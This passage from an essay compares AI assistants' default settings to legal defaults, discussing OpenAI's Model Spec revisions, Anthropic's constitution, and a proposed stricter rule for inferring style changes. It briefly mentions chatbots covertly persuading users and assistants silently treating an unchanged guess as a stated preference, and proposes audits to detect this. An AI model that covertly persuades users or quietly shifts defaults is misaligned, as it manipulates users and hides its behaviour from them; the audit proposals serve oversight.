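| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | By explicit instruction only |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | By explicit instruction or by implication |

OpenAI requires an explicit instruction for the middle group so that changes stay visible and these defaults don't "quietly drift based on vibes". Similarly, a seller who excludes the warranty of merchantability must use particular words.

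Guideline-level defaults are the most exposed to the feedback loop because the model can change them without an instruction. OpenAI may have increased that exposure when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company removed most of its detailed rules on style, which should now depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It also added guidance on how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The effect may be small, since Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in practice.

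A stricter altering rule, also a new proposal, would fit the evidence better. A model could infer a change to a style default only from something the user does, such as shortening a summary or asking for more detail. Leaving three summaries unedited would not count. The model would still adapt to people who never write explicit instructions, but more slowly to those who are content and say nothing.

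Anthropic has published a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. Anthropic says it covers how Claude should be helpful to the company, the businesses that build products on its models, and the people who use them. These businesses matter for defaults because they can act like the law firm that supplies the template. A user may think she is seeing the model's own guess when a business has chosen the setting or, as in *VISTA*, told the agent not to ask.

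OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This addresses the first of Willis's conditions for a default to fail, which is that a firm has a strong motive to work against it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully match the document. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending chatbots the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. Auditors could check defaults in a similar way, by sending an assistant the same open-ended request from a new account, an account with a stated preference, and an account whose user left the assistant's guess unchanged. If the last two get the same treatment, the assistant is treating an unchanged guess as a stated preference.
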